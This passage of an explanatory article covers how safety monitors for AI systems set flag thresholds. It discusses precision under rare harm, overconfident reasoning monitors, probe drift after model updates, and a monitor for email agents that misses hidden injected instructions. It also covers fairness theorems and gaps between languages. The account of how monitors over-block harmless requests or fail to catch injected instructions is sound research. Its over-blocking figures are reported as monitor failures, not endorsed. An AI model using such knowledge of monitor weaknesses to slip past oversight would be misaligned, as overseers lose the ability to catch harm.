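*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) derives this condition for deciding which inputs a simple model can handle in place of a complex one. The algebra is the same for a monitor.

For the example monitor and a precision of 50%, the right-hand side is about 10,000. This is the ratio from the first section, and at this ratio the monitor catches only 11 of the 100 harmful exchanges. A precision of 90% requires a ratio of about 90,000, which raises the threshold to about 5.05, and the monitor then catches two.

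If a monitor's scores for harmful and harmless exchanges follow two bell curves, a high enough threshold can meet any precision requirement. Raising the threshold also means catching fewer harmful exchanges, so a limit on wrong flags needs to be paired with a minimum catch rate. To catch 95 harmful exchanges a day with half of its flags correct, the monitor could flag at most 95 of the 999,900 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 0.0095%. The centres of the two curves would have to be 5.38 standard deviations apart instead of 3.

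Other detectors can't meet the requirement at any threshold. Suppose a detector gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless exchanges. Any threshold that flags anything then has an FPR of at least 1%. Since the TPR can't exceed 100%, the ratio of TPR to FPR can't exceed 100. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the precision is never above 1%.

### Why averages mislead at strict limits

On the ROC graph, TPR / FPR is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to a point on the curve. For 50% precision in the example, the curve has to reach a line with a slope of 9,999, which meets the top of the graph at an FPR of 0.01%. The rest of the horizontal axis is irrelevant, but the most common summary of a detector, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averages over the whole axis. The example monitor's AUC is the 98% from the first section, which is the chance that a harmful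 exchange scores higher than a harmless one.

A high enough AUC guarantees that some threshold reaches the required precision. Uddin and colleagues show that if the required ratio is C and the ROC curve has no dents, an AUC of 1 − 1/(2C) is enough. In the example that is 99.995%. The example monitor falls far short of this and still reaches 50% precision, though it catches little. In one of Uddin and colleagues' experiments, the guarantee required an AUC of 0.76, but a detector with an AUC of 0.57 still met the limit while handling 24% of the inputs. AUC is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector can meet a strict limit. Detectors can also rank differently by AUC than by their performance at such a limit. Chen, Kur and colleagues compared methods for spotting unsafe requests on six language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), and found that the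 ranking of methods was less consistent by TPR at a 5% FPR than by AUC.

The clearest evidence concerns monitors that reason in words before they decide. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran the same models with and without written reasoning on two tasks. One was to judge whether a request or a response was safe. The other was to judge whether an answer was supported by the documents supplied with it. The score was the probability that the model gave to the word for a bad verdict, such as "Unsafe". For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on safety judgements, the results were:

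| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Harmful cases caught at a 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |

The accuracy figures use the model's ordinary threshold of 0.5, at which the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful cases but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. On XSTest, a test set designed to expose excessive caution, it caught 97.4% of harmful responses at the ordinary threshold and none at a 1% false positive rate.

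The cause seems to be overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even in cases that the model got wrong. The researchers followed one harmless request, for a short video script about making money with AI tools, and measured the probability of "Unsafe" after each word of the model's reasoning. The probability climbed from 9% to 99% as the model speculated about scams and get-rich-quick schemes. When many harmless requests score that high, no threshold can separate them from the harmful ones.

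The conference version of *Reasoning's Razor* (2026) gives averages for 19 combinations of model and task. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them but lowered the catch rate at a 1% FPR in all 19. Some individual datasets were exceptions. On questions about Covid-19, for example, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised the catch rate to 79.2%, and on the other datasets the average generally matched or beat the better of the two. To use this remedy, an operator has to run the model both ways. The models tested were open ones from 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

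Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same problem in a monitor that also reads images. The monitor has 3 billion parameters and writes about 238 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Na compared it with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter monitor that gives a score directly. On harmful responses, their F1 scores (which combine precision and catch rate) were nearly equal, at 76.6 for the reasoning monitor and 77.3 for ResponseGuard. But 99.8% of the reasoning monitor's scores were at 0 or 1, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its catch rate.

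Ties alone could produce a loss of this size. If a monitor gives 10% of harmless cases a score of 1, it can use those flags within a 1% limit only by acting on a random tenth of them, as the Neyman–Pearson rule does with tied cases. The monitor then keeps a tenth of its catches. ResponseGuard's scores were much more spread out and fairly well calibrated, so its threshold can be adjusted. But Na doesn't report its catch rate at a 1% FPR, so the size of its advantage there is unknown.

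Even a 1% limit on the false positive rate is loose when harm is rare. At that limit, the Llama model without reasoning caught 40% of harmful cases. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

### From a test sample to a true rate

Operators estimate the false positive rate from a sample, so the true rate may be higher than the measured one. Suppose an operator tests a monitor on 1,000 harmless exchanges and chooses the threshold that flags exactly ten of them. The measured rate is 1%, but there is about a 46% chance that the true rate is higher. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) gives this risk as a reason not to set the measured rate equal to the limit.

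Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, provide a method for setting a threshold so that the rate of false alarms has at most a small probability δ of exceeding a limit c. The operator chooses c and δ, and the method picks the threshold from the ranked scores of harmless cases that the detector has not trained on. With 1,000 such cases, a 1% limit and a δ of 5%, the threshold may flag only five of them rather than ten. With this safety margin, the example monitor finds around 66 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 75. With 100,000 harmless cases it would find about 74, because more data allows a smaller margin.

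There is also a minimum sample size. The most cautious threshold the method can choose is the highest score in the sample. Its true FPR exceeds c only if none of the n cases came from the top-scoring share c of all harmless cases, and the chance of that is (1 − c)ⁿ. Keeping this chance at or below δ requires:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − c)

With δ at 5%, guaranteeing a 1% limit on false alarms takes 299 harmless cases, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. In the example, a monitor that catches half of the harmful cases would need a limit of 0.005% for half of its flags to be right, and guaranteeing that limit takes about 60,000 harmless cases. Guaranteeing a limit on misses takes harmful cases instead, which are usually much harder to collect.

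These guarantees assume that future harmless exchanges resemble the sample and that the detector scores them the same way. Conformal methods, another way to get such guarantees, rely on a similar assumption. These assumptions can fail when companies update their models or users change what they ask for.

### When the model changes

Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. They take little compute to run, but they depend on the model they were built for. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of such probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. They tested 16 updates to publicly available models, two of them with two datasets each, for a total of 18 cases.

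The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. After the same update, a probe reading the middle of the network flagged 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5%. Detection improved in all ten cases where the false positive rate at least doubled, so the failure was over-blocking. When Mistral's instruction-following model moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's detection rate instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

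The AUC hardly changed in any of these 18 cases. It moved by at most 0.0058, and a check for outdated probes based on AUC raised no warnings. In the example monitor, if an update adds 1 to every score, harmful exchanges still outrank harmless ones as often as before, so the AUC stays at 98%. But the false positive rate at the old threshold of 3.09 rises from 0.1% to 1.8%.

These results probably exaggerate the risk for a typical update to a chatbot. Most of the large changes came from turning a base model into one that follows instructions, and in those tests the researchers also fed prompts to the new model without its usual chat formatting. Of the eight updates to models that already followed instructions, two changed the false positive rate by a factor of two or more. That is still too many for an operator who has promised to stay under a limit. Even 25 training steps on a safety dataset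 raised the false positive rate to 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer of the network, compared with 1.6 times at worst for the same amount of training on general instructions.

### When the requests change

A threshold can also fail when the model stays the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public monitor for AI agents that handle email. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the emails the agent has read, because a close match may mean that the agent is passing on malicious instructions hidden in one of them. Legitimate replies can also match closely, such as when a user asks the agent to quote one of the emails.

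Xiao chose a threshold using 192 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The limit was three false alarms per model, and there were none. Xiao then ran the monitor on 192 new harmless replies from each model. The kinds of task were the same (acknowledging, quoting, paraphrasing and reusing a template), but the requests were worded differently and the emails had a new format. The monitor flagged 15 of Luna's replies (8%) and 69 of Sol's (36%).

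The stricter threshold also removed nearly all of DonkeyRail's benefit. Luna produced 19 replies whose hidden instructions went on to affect two further agents. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these replies at its default threshold and one at the stricter threshold. The operator would have lost ten detections to get a false positive rate that was low only temporarily.

If the 192 calibration replies had been independent and typical of later ones, a true rate above about 1.6% would have been unlikely, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. But half of the test replies involved quoting or reusing text, and DonkeyRail relies on overlapping words, so a better monitor might make far fewer errors on ordinary email. Xiao's result still shows that a clean calibration test can be a poor guide to how a monitor handles requests that are phrased differently, even for the same tasks.

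### What it costs to keep a limit

Defenders of limits reply that operators should recalibrate, leave a margin and watch the error rates in use. Recalibration can work well. In their first group of nine cases, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. The average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in every case, and no one had to label new data. But the stored prompts must resemble current traffic, and Xiao's calibration replies did not resemble the later ones closely enough. A new threshold also doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after recalibration.

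A margin can absorb some drift, but a large margin makes the monitor miss more harmful exchanges. To keep the rate within a 1% limit after a fifteenfold rise like the one in the Mistral case, the operator would have to start with a rate of about 0.067%. The example monitor would then catch 42 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 75.

An operator can check the false positive rate on live traffic much more easily than the miss rate. When harm is rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of all exchanges that the monitor flags is close to its false positive rate. In the example, a threshold of 3.09 produces about 1,046 flags in a million exchanges, and the operator would notice within a day if that number doubled. The 54 missed exchanges are among the almost 999,000 that passed, and reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would find about 0.5 misses on average. An operator can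 therefore promise a limit on false positives and easily check that it holds, while a promise about misses depends mostly on tests done beforehand. This is a problem for the limit view, because people often most want to rule out misses.

Keeping the flagged share constant can also reduce detection when harmful prompts become more common. Shire and Kim tried a method that carries the threshold over to the updated model by matching its rank among the scores of live, unlabelled prompts. It worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold as if the extra high scores were drift, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

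A limit on the overall rate can also hide large differences between users. In the two groups from the first section, the scores of harmless exchanges are centred at 0 for one group and 0.5 for the other. At a threshold of 3.09, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges from the first group and about 0.5% from the second. To meet the 0.1% limit for both groups with a single threshold, an operator has to raise it to 3.59, and the monitor then catches 28 of every 100 harmful exchanges instead of 46.

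## The view that the requirements contradict one another: results from fairness research

A threshold of 3.59 keeps the example monitor within its 0.1% limit for both groups of users, but the monitor then flags about 0.017% of harmless exchanges in one group and 0.1% in the other, about six times the rate. An operator could also require the two rates to be equal. Fairness researchers, who study how predictions affect different groups of people, have proved that several natural requirements of this kind can't all be met at once. On this view, the operator has to decide which form of equal treatment to give up, however carefully they weigh consequences or choose limits.

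The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The modern work began with a dispute about criminal justice.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on answers to questions about things such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated black defendants low-risk about half as often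 as white defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, meaning that about the same share of people who received it in each group went on to reoffend. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that individual scores also corresponded to similar reoffending rates in both groups. For example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

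Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 of the defendants and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups. Its precision was also about equal for the two groups at every cut-off from 4 upwards, but its error rates differed across the whole range of cut-offs, including the cut-off of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, as measured by new arrests. Chouldechova showed that this difference in base rates made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

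### Why calibrated scores cannot also be balanced

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result about scores that a reader can interpret as probabilities. Call a case positive if it has the property that the score predicts, such as a new arrest or a harmful exchange. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated in each group separately.
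- Balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration means that a judge or reviewer has no reason to read the same score differently for different groups. The balance conditions protect people who behave alike from getting different average scores in different groups. If harmless users in one group score higher on average than harmless users in another, they face more suspicion though they have done nothing to deserve it.

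The proof starts from the total of the scores in a group. If 100 people have a score of 20%, their scores add up to 20, and calibration requires that 20 of those people be positive. The same holds for every other score, so the total for the whole group equals its number of positive cases. Dividing both by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate b.

Now let x be the average score of the negative cases and y the average score of the positive cases. Negative cases make up a share 1 − b of the group and positive cases a share b, so:

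(1 − b)x + by = b

This rearranges to x = b / (1 − b) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, b / (1 − b) differs too, so the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0. Every positive case then has a score of 100% and every negative case a score of 0%. The three conditions can therefore all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

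In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% in one group and 39% in the other. If a calibrated score averages 60% for people who reoffend in both groups, it must average about 42% for people who don't reoffend in the first group and about 26% for those in the second. This is true however the scores are produced, so the result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions hold to within a small error, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The approximation becomes exact as the error shrinks to zero.

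### Equal precision or equal error rates

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as flagging or passing an exchange, and it follows from the formula for precision. There are FPR × (1 − b) wrong flags for every TPR × b correct ones, and this ratio equals (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the precision. Writing TPR as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, and rearranging gives:

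FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For COMPAS, equal precision and equal miss rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS had a lower miss rate for black defendants.

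The effect can be much larger for a content monitor, because the amount of harm can differ between groups by a factor of ten or more. Suppose that a chatbot serves two countries, and that a fraud ring operates in Country A. There, 1% of exchanges are harmful, compared with 0.1% in Country B. The operator can ask for equal precision and equal miss rates, or for equal error rates of both kinds:

| What the operator equalises | Country | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
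|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and misses | A | 80% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Precision and misses | B | 80% | 0.08% | 50% |
| Both error rates | A | 80% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Both error rates | B | 80% | 0.8% | 9% |

In the first arrangement, a harmless user in Country A is ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in Country B, only because of what the fraud ring does. In the second, harmless users in both countries run the same risk, but 91% of the flags in Country B are wrong.

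The first arrangement also requires a better detector in Country B than in Country A. With bell curves like those of the example monitor, the centres would have to be about 3.2 standard deviations apart in Country A and 4.0 in Country B. An operator whose detector is equally good in both countries can't have equal precision and equal misses at these levels.

How much the imbalance matters depends on what a flag does. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not have reoffended, one group's average extra penalty is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. But some courts use risk scores to decide who receives help to stay out of trouble. A false positive may then benefit the defendant, and the group with more false negatives has the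 stronger complaint.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. The theorems are often summarised as showing that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible, which goes too far. In the second arrangement above, for example, the monitor could give flagged exchanges a risk of 50% in Country A and 9% in Country B, and all other exchanges a risk of 0.2% and 0.02% respectively. These scores are calibrated in both countries, and a single threshold of 5% catches 80% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.8% of harmless ones in each. Precision still differs between the countries, as Chouldechova's formula requires, and so does the average score of harmless exchanges.

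*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies when such scores exist for a decision-maker who applies the same rule to everyone. Using them usually reduces accuracy, because equal error rates generally require decisions that differ from the most accurate ones. In the example, the monitor's scores have to leave out any finer information about risk. An operator who used a threshold of 20% instead of 5% would also never flag anything in Country B. Another option is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose one called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equal error rates.

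### Separate thresholds for each group

An operator who cares most about equal error rates can give each group its own threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) derives the best way to do this for two requirements. Equalised odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only that people who merit the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. When a monitor's good outcome is letting a harmless request through, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

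The example monitor has two groups of users, a standard group and a dialect group, and the dialect group's harmless exchanges score 0.5 higher. Thresholds of 3.09 for the standard group and 3.59 for the dialect group give both a false positive rate of 0.1%. Compared with a threshold of 3.59 for everyone, this raises the catch rate from 28% to 46% in the standard group but leaves it at 28% in the dialect group.

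Equalised odds would require the two catch rates to match as well. The dialect group's ROC curve is lower throughout, because its centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3. Changing the threshold cannot raise that curve, so the operator has to make the monitor worse for the standard group. Hardt and colleagues allow the threshold to vary at random for this purpose. The operator could use a threshold of 3.59 for the standard group too, which lowers its catch rate to 28%. Flagging about 0.08% of that group's exchanges at random would then raise its false positive rate to 0.1%, without any benefit to the dialect group.

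In general, the best ROC curve under equalised odds is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a poor detector for any group then worsens the decision-maker's own results, which gives the decision-maker a reason to improve it. That argument is weaker for a safety monitor than for a bank's lending model, because much of the harm a monitor misses falls on third parties.

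Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue against separate risk thresholds for different groups. If a wrongful detention is equally bad whoever suffers it, and so is a crime, then weighing the two harms gives one threshold for everyone. With two thresholds, a court releases some people from one group while detaining lower-risk people from the other. Detaining the higher-risk people instead would prevent more crime with the same number of detentions.

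They estimated the size of this effect for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, using a new risk model and detaining the riskiest 30%. With a single threshold, the court would detain 32% of the black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, and 14% of the white defendants who would not have. Thresholds that equalised these rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. Detaining an equal share of each group raised violent crime by an estimated 9%.

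These figures cover only immediate effects, not what a large racial gap in detention does to families or to trust in the courts, and they use new arrests to measure crime. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on the exact figures or on different base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that two groups with the same average risk can have different false positive rates at the same threshold because risk is more spread out in one of them.

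The single threshold applies to calibrated risk, not to a monitor's raw score. When the same raw score means different risks in two groups, one risk threshold corresponds to two raw thresholds. An operator can therefore use different raw thresholds for two languages and still hold every user to the same standard of evidence.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much balance is possible if the scores must stay calibrated. They found that calibrated scores can meet one condition on errors, such as balance for the positive class, but usually not two. To meet that one condition, they withhold information from the group that the model serves better by replacing the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate.

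Suppose that harmful exchanges have an average score of 40% in Country A and 20% in Country B. To bring A's average down to 20%, the monitor has to replace its score with a risk of 1% for 51% of A's exchanges. The scores remain calibrated, but users in Country B gain nothing and the monitor misses more harm in Country A. The average score of harmless exchanges in A also rises, from about 0.6% to 0.8%. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can do better starting from the same scores. They consider the result unsatisfactory, especially in health care and criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to satisfy both only partly.

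### How close is close enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed groups to differ by a few percentage points in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that met all three requirements. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten points increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. At a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

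They then searched real data for selections of people that met all three requirements without losing precision. In data on employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across racial groups, they found such selections at every size they tried. In data on one Ukrainian school exam, with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, there were none. In a diabetes dataset, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, they existed only at sizes between 5% and 10% of patients. Dividing people into finer groups, such as by both race and sex, tends to make the problem harder, because the gap between the highest and lowest base rates can only stay the same or grow.

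Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to pick each selection in their search. They show that a fair selection is often mathematically possible, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find one.

Tolerances in percentage points also work badly when harm is rare. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false positive rates in Countries A and B were about 0.8% and 0.08%. An auditor who allowed a gap of five percentage points would report no problem, because the rates differ by less than one. But someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges a year with the chatbot should expect about eight wrongful flags in Country A and fewer than one in Country B. For a monitor that screens the same people repeatedly, the ratio of the rates is usually a better measure than the difference.

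Matsui Smola and Smola give a formula for how much inequality is unavoidable if groups should have both equal flag rates and equal error rates. Add the gap in the share of cases flagged to the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. This sum must be at least:

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

The base rates in Broward County differ by 12 percentage points, so a classifier whose TPR is 40 points above its FPR must have gaps that add up to at least 4.8 points. That is much smaller than the 18-point gap in false positive rates that Corbett-Davies and colleagues found with a single threshold. The formula shows that an unavoidable gap need not be large, though it doesn't cover precision or calibration, which impose further limits.

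### Does fairness require equal error rates?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that the incompatibility of these requirements is less troubling if some of them have nothing to do with fairness. He lists eleven statistical criteria, including equal error rates, equal precision and the three that Kleinberg and colleagues use. He concludes that none of them is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration.

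His argument uses coin flips. Each person holds a coin, and an algorithm predicts whether it will land heads. The algorithm knows each coin's exact bias, reports it as the risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. In Room A, ten people hold coins that land heads 90% of the time and ten hold coins that land heads 10% of the time. In Room B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Half of the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal.

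The expected false positive rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. The expected miss rate differs by the same amount, and precision is 90% in Room A and 60% in Room B. Yet the algorithm does not use information about which room anyone is in, and no other algorithm could predict better, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. With these round numbers, the algorithm happens to satisfy a few of the eleven criteria, such as predicting heads equally often in both rooms, but Hedden shows that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all of them except calibration.

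A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that the algorithm in the coin example bases its prediction about each person entirely on that person's own coin. Most machine learning predicts what one person will do from data about other people who seem similar. The example therefore doesn't settle whether equal error rates are necessary for that kind of prediction.

The objection applies to most AI monitors. When the example monitor gives a high score to a harmless exchange in an unfamiliar dialect, it relies on patterns in other people's messages, and those patterns fit some users better than others. The coin holders in Hedden's example can't object on this ground, because nobody could know more about their coins. His argument still shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. He also accepts that they may be evidence of unfairness, which gives an operator good reason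 to investigate them.

Calibration alone doesn't protect people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The official's algorithm divides black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All these scores are calibrated. But with a threshold of 30%, the court detains only black defendants, because the algorithm ignored everything that distinguishes one white defendant from another. A monitor that can't read a language may similarly give every exchange in that language the average risk. Its scores are then calibrated, but it never flags those exchanges, so people who use the language have no protection.

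Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of comparisons between groups can certify that an algorithm is fair. If the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference, even when base rates are equal. The practical effect varies, and in their tests on COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two best-chosen criteria was too small to measure.

Hardt and colleagues show another limit of such tests by constructing two situations with identical statistics for scores, outcomes and groups. In the first, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the second, it uses only a feature that directly affects the outcome, such as income in a loan decision. Many people would call the score unfair in the first situation and reasonable in the second, but no test of its outputs can tell the two situations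 apart.

### Gaps between languages and dialects

AI guardrails often make different errors in different languages, and the theorems explain only part of this. A gap can arise because harm is more common in one group, because the threshold suits one group's scores better, or because the detector is worse at reading one group's messages. The example monitor shows how these causes differ. Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so the operator wants to flag anything with a risk of about 1% or more:

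| Group | Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard group | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% |
| Dialect group, same threshold | 3.04 | 49% | 0.56% |
| Dialect group, threshold for a 1% risk | 3.59 | 28% | 0.10% |
| Group with ten times as much harm, threshold for a 1% risk | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |

Giving the dialect group its own threshold removes the extra false positives, but the monitor then misses more harm. Only a better detector can avoid both problems. The theorems describe the kind of gap seen in the last group. Its detector is the same as the standard group's, but its false positive rate is ten times as high because the operator applies the same standard of risk to a group with more harm.

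Researchers can rule out different base rates as the cause of unequal error rates by testing the same content in several forms. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated 4,616 prompts for image generators from standard American English into five other varieties, including African American, Indian and Jamaican English. The share of harmful prompts was therefore the same in every variety. Compared with the standard English prompts, one filter wrongly flagged more of the harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed more of the harmful dialect prompts. The translations may differ from what speakers of these dialects would write.

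Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, also evaluated detectors separately from their thresholds. They tested five open moderation systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. The test cases included contrasting uses of language, such as a slur that attacks someone and the same word in a statement of solidarity. For each language, they measured how well each system ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold or base rate. They compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases.

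The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. Some cases are hard for everyone, so a low score without this comparison would not show that the system was at fault. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. One system had its highest false positive rate and its highest miss rate in the same language. Changing the threshold for that language would lower one rate and raise the other.

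Sabadin and colleagues also suggest a way to recognise a badly placed threshold. If languages with more false positives tend to have fewer misses, the system is probably too strict in some languages and too lenient in others, and a separate threshold for each language could help. Not finding this pattern proves little, because a poor detector can spread its errors evenly.

An audit that reports only false positives can mislead badly. In the study, the language a system handled worst could appear to be the one it treated most fairly. A system that hardly recognises harm in a language may flag almost nothing in it, which gives harmless users a very low false positive rate but leaves victims unprotected. *SingGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of several guardrails, which achieved high precision on non-English prompts by flagging few of them and missed much of the harm. Auditors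 also need to allow for chance, because with eleven languages the measured gap between the best and the worst will be above zero even if a system serves all of them equally well.

Some gaps between languages are small. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested the safeguards of language models themselves and found that protection in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, with the weakest results for jailbreaks. Developers can also address the causes of some gaps. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to stop a guardrail from treating a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a 270-million-parameter model trained on English and African-language data was competitive with a 9-billion-parameter guardrail across ten African languages. This suggests that a lack of suitable training data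 causes much of the gap in those languages.

Base rates can be wrong because they depend on who labels the data. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew the dialect its author probably used. If annotators mislabel harmless messages in a dialect, harm will appear more common among its speakers than it is. A monitor calibrated to those labels will flag more of their harmless messages, and an auditor who trusts the labels may excuse the gap as mathematically unavoidable.

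## Temperature and abstention: what these settings can and cannot reconcile

An operator who finds no workable threshold can still adjust two other settings, the temperature and the abstention rate.

### Temperature with two classes

A monitor that only separates harmful cases from harmless ones usually computes a number z for each case and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so z is the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. With a temperature T, the monitor reports σ(z/T) instead. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%.

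Suppose the monitor flags a case when the reported probability exceeds a threshold t. Since σ(x) is greater than t exactly when x is greater than ln(t / (1 − t)):

σ(z/T) > t is the same as z > T × ln(t / (1 − t))

The right-hand side is an ordinary threshold on z, so changing the temperature moves the monitor to another point on its existing ROC curve. The operator could reach the same point by changing t. When t is 50%, the logarithm is zero and the temperature changes no decisions.

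Temperature still matters for calibration. For the example monitor, z = (3 × score) − 13.7. Suppose an overconfident version doubles every z, so that an exchange with odds of harm of 1 to 100 gets reported odds of 1 to 10,000. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms flags anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of harm. With the overconfident probabilities, that rule catches 21 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 49. A temperature of 2 corrects the probabilities and restores the 49. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,001 would flag the same exchanges, but anyone who read the probabilities would still misjudge the risk.

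Developers usually fit the temperature to labelled cases that the model has not trained on, picking the value that makes the true labels most probable. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many neural networks were overconfident and that fitting this one number corrected much of the overconfidence.

Temperature can't correct every kind of error. If harm becomes ten times as common, every z should rise by about 2.3, but temperature only rescales z, so a z of zero stays at zero. A single temperature also can't calibrate the example monitor for both groups. An exchange that scores 3.09 has a 1.2% chance of being harmful if it comes from the standard group and about 0.3% if it comes from the dialect group, but at any temperature the monitor assigns the same probability in both cases. Temperature also leaves tied scores tied, so it doesn't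 help reasoning monitors whose scores cluster at 0 and 1.

### Several classes and sets of labels

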